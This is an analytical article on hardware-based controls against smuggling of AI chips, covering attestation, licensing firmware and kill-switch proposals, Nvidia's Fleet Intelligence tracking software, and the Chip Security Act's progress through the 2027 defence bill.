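Nvidia told the technology press that the GeForce RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining was "not just a driver thing", according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. Nvidia said the limit required a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware. It then released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. The driver lacked the complete throttling code, AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without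 Anti-Mining Throttle* reported, so owners who installed it could mine at full speed without modifying anything.

An Nvidia spokesman told TechRadar that a driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but many other sites already had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

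Nvidia itself had supplied a driver that turned the limit off, so nobody had to break the handshake. Petrie cites the mining limiter as a sign that licensing code would be fairly easy to write, and he may be right. But the episode suggests that a manufacturer would find it harder to ensure, over many years, that no signed test version without the restriction ever got out. A rollback counter could have blocked the leaked version, but only on devices that had already been updated past it.

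The comparison is limited because the episode involved one graphics card model and one mistake, and because drivers are easier to replace than firmware that starts the chip. The RTX 3060 also had the limiter from launch, so the case doesn't show whether owners would accept a restriction on cards they already had.

### How far to trust attestation

Several of the defences above depend on attestation. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports using it, with some reservations.

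*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, is the closest outside examination of the H100's system. It found weaknesses in how data moves between the processor and the GPU, but not in the signature on the report. Some commands had encrypted contents but exposed control information, and someone in charge of the server could potentially repeat, reorder or drop them. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. They could not assess one of the six data paths they identified, because Nvidia keeps the relevant software closed.

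The H100's confidential mode also relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's AMD or Intel processor, and other researchers have found flaws in both companies' versions. If an attacker takes over that virtual machine, the GPU's guarantees fail too. This is a serious concern for licensing because the owner would control the whole server. A regulator could reduce the risk by checking the GPU's signature on its own computers.

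A regulator would still have to trust Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the result, to be honest and to keep its keys safe. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls Nvidia's mechanisms "strong" but notes that they require trust in the vendor's hierarchy of keys. Petrie recommends outside audits, attempts by independent researchers to break the system, and rewards for those who find flaws. Nvidia would have to disclose much more of the design for these measures to work well.

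### Two judgements from 2025

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) defends firmware because even imperfect security would leave fewer smuggled chips working. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) describes firmware as the fastest way to add an off-switch but warns that sophisticated physical attacks could target its single points of failure. If a chip has one signature check and one meter, an attacker has to defeat only those.

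His alternative is to build thousands of small security blocks into new chips. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data. It requests its own licences, much as a whole chip would in his firmware design for chips without spare memory. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip. The blocks store only a public key, so they hold no secret for an attacker to extract.

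The advantage comes from repetition. If an attacker had to get past 1,000 blocks, with an independent 99 per cent chance at each, the chance of getting past all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But the attempts would not be independent if all the blocks shared a design error, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs. He estimates that 10,000 blocks, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip like the H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers that transistor budget tight once designers add protection against physical attacks.

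The two publications disagree less than their recommendations suggest, because they consider different attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses mainly on keeping chips from terrorists and small pariah states. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and his more ambitious goal is to withstand a state. Chinese buyers of smuggled chips range from small resellers to organisations with far better resources, so firmware might stop some of them but not others. *Superintelligence Strategy* is persuasive about chips whose owners install the update before reselling them, but it offers no solution for chips whose owners never install the update. Petrie's blocks would not help with those chips either, since nobody can add the blocks to a finished chip.

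### When the off-switch becomes the target

A licensing system also gives attackers a new way to stop chips that their owners are entitled to use. Nvidia's signing key already carries some of this risk, because anyone who stole it could sign a harmful update, but owners can refuse to install that update. Under licensing, chips stop unless they receive new licences, so an attacker could shut down a data centre just by blocking their delivery.

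Petrie (2025) considers several versions of this danger. If someone destroyed every copy of the regulator's key, the chips that depended on it would never run again. If a network failure or an attack cut off the licence service, chips would stop as their allowances ran out. A flaw in the security blocks could halt legitimate work even without an attacker. He proposes storing backup keys in different places, issuing licences that last for days, and delivering licences in emergencies by satellite or on physical storage devices.

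Some of these precautions conflict with the purpose of licensing. Longer licences help honest owners keep their chips running through an outage, but they also give smugglers more computing. Extra copies of a signing key protect against its destruction but make it easier to steal. Requiring signatures from any two of three regulators would handle both problems better, because the system could still issue licences after losing one key, and a thief would need to steal two.

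Shared signing might also limit abuse by the authorities. A government that controlled the only key could cut off a foreign rival or a domestic critic by refusing to renew a licence. Nvidia calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". O'Gara and colleagues favour research on these mechanisms but warn that centralised control could obstruct legitimate business and infringe on personal freedoms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many countries will reject a system that lets another state disable their chips. Several proposals would require a group of governments to consent, but nobody has worked out in detail which governments would hold the keys or what would happen if they disagreed.

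## What do chipmakers and governments want, and what would the law require?

In May 2025, Nvidia publicly maintained that it could not track products after selling them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). By the end of November 2026, it was telling some cloud companies that they would have to run software that reports where their chips are. But nothing it has announced would let a government switch a chip off. Similarly, the bill now closest to passing in Congress would help BIS find diverted chips, but would not require anything that stops them working.

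### How Nvidia's position changed

In May 2025, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. China objected long before the bill was close to becoming law. At the end of July, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for China. Chinese officials warned the company about tracking features and backdoors, which are hidden ways into a device. After national security reviews, they blocked domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware.

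China's worry has some basis, since a feature that lets a foreign company locate or stop a chip could also be used against lawful customers. But China benefits if smuggled chips stay untraceable and if its companies buy from domestic suppliers, so its warnings are weak evidence about the H20 itself.

Nvidia replied in August 2025 that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should not have them. It objected to built-in controls that an owner cannot turn off, but accepted optional software that customers knowingly install. This position suited its interests in both China and the United States. According to Reuters, China had provided $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the previous fiscal year, or 13 per cent of the total, and the US Congress was considering whether to require tracking.

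The monitoring software that Nvidia announced in December 2025, now called Fleet Intelligence, fitted the same distinction. Nvidia called it "opt-in" and confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that the company's representatives had said they could implement the Act's anti-smuggling measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) quotes his summary of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia's representatives never put this in writing, the company did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster cosponsors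 the bill. His account is still plausible, given what Nvidia had already confirmed about Fleet Intelligence, but it doesn't show that tracking would work on every older chip or that a determined owner couldn't fake the result.

Nvidia said on 30 November that it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. It created several senior posts, including a chief compliance officer who will report to Jensen Huang and the board.

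The company was under great pressure at the time. Huang had resigned as chief executive in November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The press had reported on his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. The day after the announcement, House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, Mollman reports.

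Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia has shifted on consent, because neoclouds covered by the requirement can no longer choose whether to run the software, but there is no sign that it has changed its position on shutdown. The requirement also leaves out American cloud companies' data centres abroad and foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. Fleet Intelligence covers about 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were as powerful as five H100s, together they would amount to only 2 or 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

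*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also asked Congress to write into law the remote-access rules that BIS had issued earlier in November. The rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries. Nvidia added that it had "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips could go to countries of concern, and how many. In neither statement did Nvidia support a legal duty to track chips.

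### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival in AI chips, are both members, but AMD's membership alone doesn't show whether it opposes the bill.

Supporters reply that the technology already exists. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said so in 2025, and independent experts told Reuters that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that Google tracks its own AI chips across its data centres. This is a useful precedent for building a tracking system, but a weaker one for enforcing export rules, because Google owns both the chips and the data centres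 and has no reason to evade its own tracking.

It was fair to call ping-based tracking "untested" on a large scale, since the public evidence comes mostly from prototypes. Calling it "infeasible" is much harder to defend now that the association's best-known member describes its own software as a way to verify location. The objection is also weaker against the current version of the bill, which would accept inspections, and Nvidia already carries those out.

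### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsors the Act in the House, where the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. On 28 June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a revised text to the annual defence bill. Negotiators may have changed the wording since, but the June text is detailed enough to show how the law would probably work.

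It defines a "chip security mechanism" as a security mechanism that relies on software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. It lists these options:

- periodic inspections or stock counts at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- location pings that use secure software or firmware and a trusted landmark server
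- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

The "attestations" in the text are company statements, not the signed reports that an H100 can produce. A company could make such a statement after counting its servers by hand, so an exporter might be able to comply without changing a chip's firmware.

The Act does not direct Commerce to mandate any location check that needs physical changes to hardware, which suggests that any pings Commerce wants would rely on software and firmware. The Act would apply to data centre chips such as the H100 and to the computers that contain them, but not to chips inside the United States.

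Commerce would have to send Congress a report within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and impose the requirement within one year. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the report would be due by 29 July 2027, the proposed regulations by 27 September and the final rule by the end of that year. Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to complete its first review of stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require any it found appropriate.

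In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, calls this timetable far too slow, but notes that the deadlines are upper limits and Commerce could move faster. Rehman also argues, and it seems right, that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Commerce could fix this by requiring short-notice visits, but the text does not oblige it to.

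Commerce would have much of the control over how strict the requirement is. The committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only to the extent consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's own report. Commerce could also waive any requirement if it found that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

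### An H100 that never changes hands

The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip from the United States, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. Its definitions come from the 2018 export control law, under which an in-country transfer is a change in the product's end use or end user.

Suppose a Malaysian company bought an H100 in 2024 and has used it for the same work in the same data centre ever since. If it carries on, there is no export, re-export or transfer, so it would not need to add a mechanism. If it sold the chip to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, that would be an in-country transfer, and the chip would need one. A sale to a company in Thailand would be a re-export, so the chip would need one then too. Smuggling the chip to China would also count as a re-export, but a smuggler is already breaking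 the law and is unlikely to arrange an inspection.

The phrase "is exported" probably doesn't cover chips that left the United States years ago. A separate clause lets Commerce check the ownership and location of any chip that "has been exported", which suggests that the drafters knew how to include past exports when they wanted to.

That clause does cover the Malaysian H100. Commerce could try to verify where the chip was and who owned it, and could add it to a register of exported chips. But the related power to demand information applies to companies involved with a chip "being exported", again in the present tense. For a chip that left years ago, Commerce might have to rely on the owner's cooperation, a visit or Nvidia's sales records. The Act would not clearly require the owner to install new firmware.

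The same gap covers every chip that leaves the United States before the rule takes effect, including those shipped during the year Commerce has to write it. Buyers who wanted to avoid tracking would have a reason to order early. The gap would narrow as owners resold their chips, at least when they did so openly.

### From blocking chips to counting them

In May 2025, Foster told Reuters that he would introduce a bill to track chips and prevent them from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. He acknowledged that the boot lock would be harder to build. The *Chip Security Act*, which Huizenga introduced that month, kept the tracking but left the disabling of chips for later study.

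| | Foster's plan, May 2025 | Huizenga's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Six months to write rules | 180 days | One year |
| Main requirement | Location tracking | Location verification on each chip before export | Pings, inspections, company statements or another approved method |
| Unlicensed or diverted chips | Would not boot | Commerce studies ways to alter how they work | No instruction to require a kill switch |
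| Stronger mechanisms later | Not specified | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The 2025 bill could have led to something like Petrie's licensing scheme. It would have required Commerce to examine ways to modify "illicitly acquired" chips and ways to check what work a chip was doing. If Commerce found such a method appropriate, it would have had two years to require it on future exports. The June 2026 text mentions neither kind of method, but it still lets Commerce study other ways to prevent unauthorised use.

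The Act also contains a clause on kill switches and geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside an approved area). Under this clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions. Commerce would therefore have no duty under the Act to impose a licensing rule, but the clause doesn't ban one. Another clause preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws. Whether those powers would let Commerce require licensing firmware is a separate legal question, and chipmakers would probably contest it.

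The 2025 bill required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The June text lets Commerce decide whether to require reports, but the requirement could apply whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. If Commerce did so, a company would have to report such a failure even if it had no evidence of smuggling.

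Huizenga said in March that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical help (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The changes address the industry's main complaints, since exporters would have more time and more ways to comply.

### Progress in the defence bill

The Act's best chance of becoming law is through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The House and Senate then have to agree on one text.

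On 3 December, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the final approval needed and that leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include three bills. These are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

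By 5 December negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not voted on it. That day Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, described the measures as something the Senate was "about to do", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Passage looked likely, but a late change was possible. Faisal notes that Nvidia, with White House backing, helped remove a chip measure from the previous year's defence bill.

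### Finding chips, approving sales and switching chips off

Current policy mainly aims to detect diversion. The Chip Security Act's main requirement and the Fleet Intelligence records that go to BIS both serve this purpose. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Even a rough, country-level location would help it separate chips that have almost certainly not been smuggled from those that deserve a closer look. CSET's simulations support this use of pings. Detection wouldn't stop a diverted chip from working, so the benefit comes from punishing the people involved and refusing to sell them more chips.

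The same mechanisms could also lead BIS to permit sales it would otherwise refuse, as RAND suggested in 2024. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend any changes that would allow more flexibility about where protected chips can go, but it wouldn't have to approve anything. Some sellers already hope for such a bargain. BIS's November rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval.

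Such a bargain would depend more on the mechanism working. Suppose BIS approves a sale of 10,000 chips only because the buyer agrees to tracking, and 5 per cent of them still end up in China. Those 500 chips would have got there because BIS trusted the tracking, since it would otherwise have refused the sale. If BIS would have approved the sale anyway, tracking could only reduce the number of chips diverted. A method good enough to help investigators may therefore not be good enough to justify riskier exports.

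Fleet Intelligence cannot disable diverted chips, and the Chip Security Act would not require disabling them. Foster still supports the idea, and he told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The bill would revive the most contentious part of his 2025 plan and bring Congress much closer to the licensing firmware that Petrie proposed.
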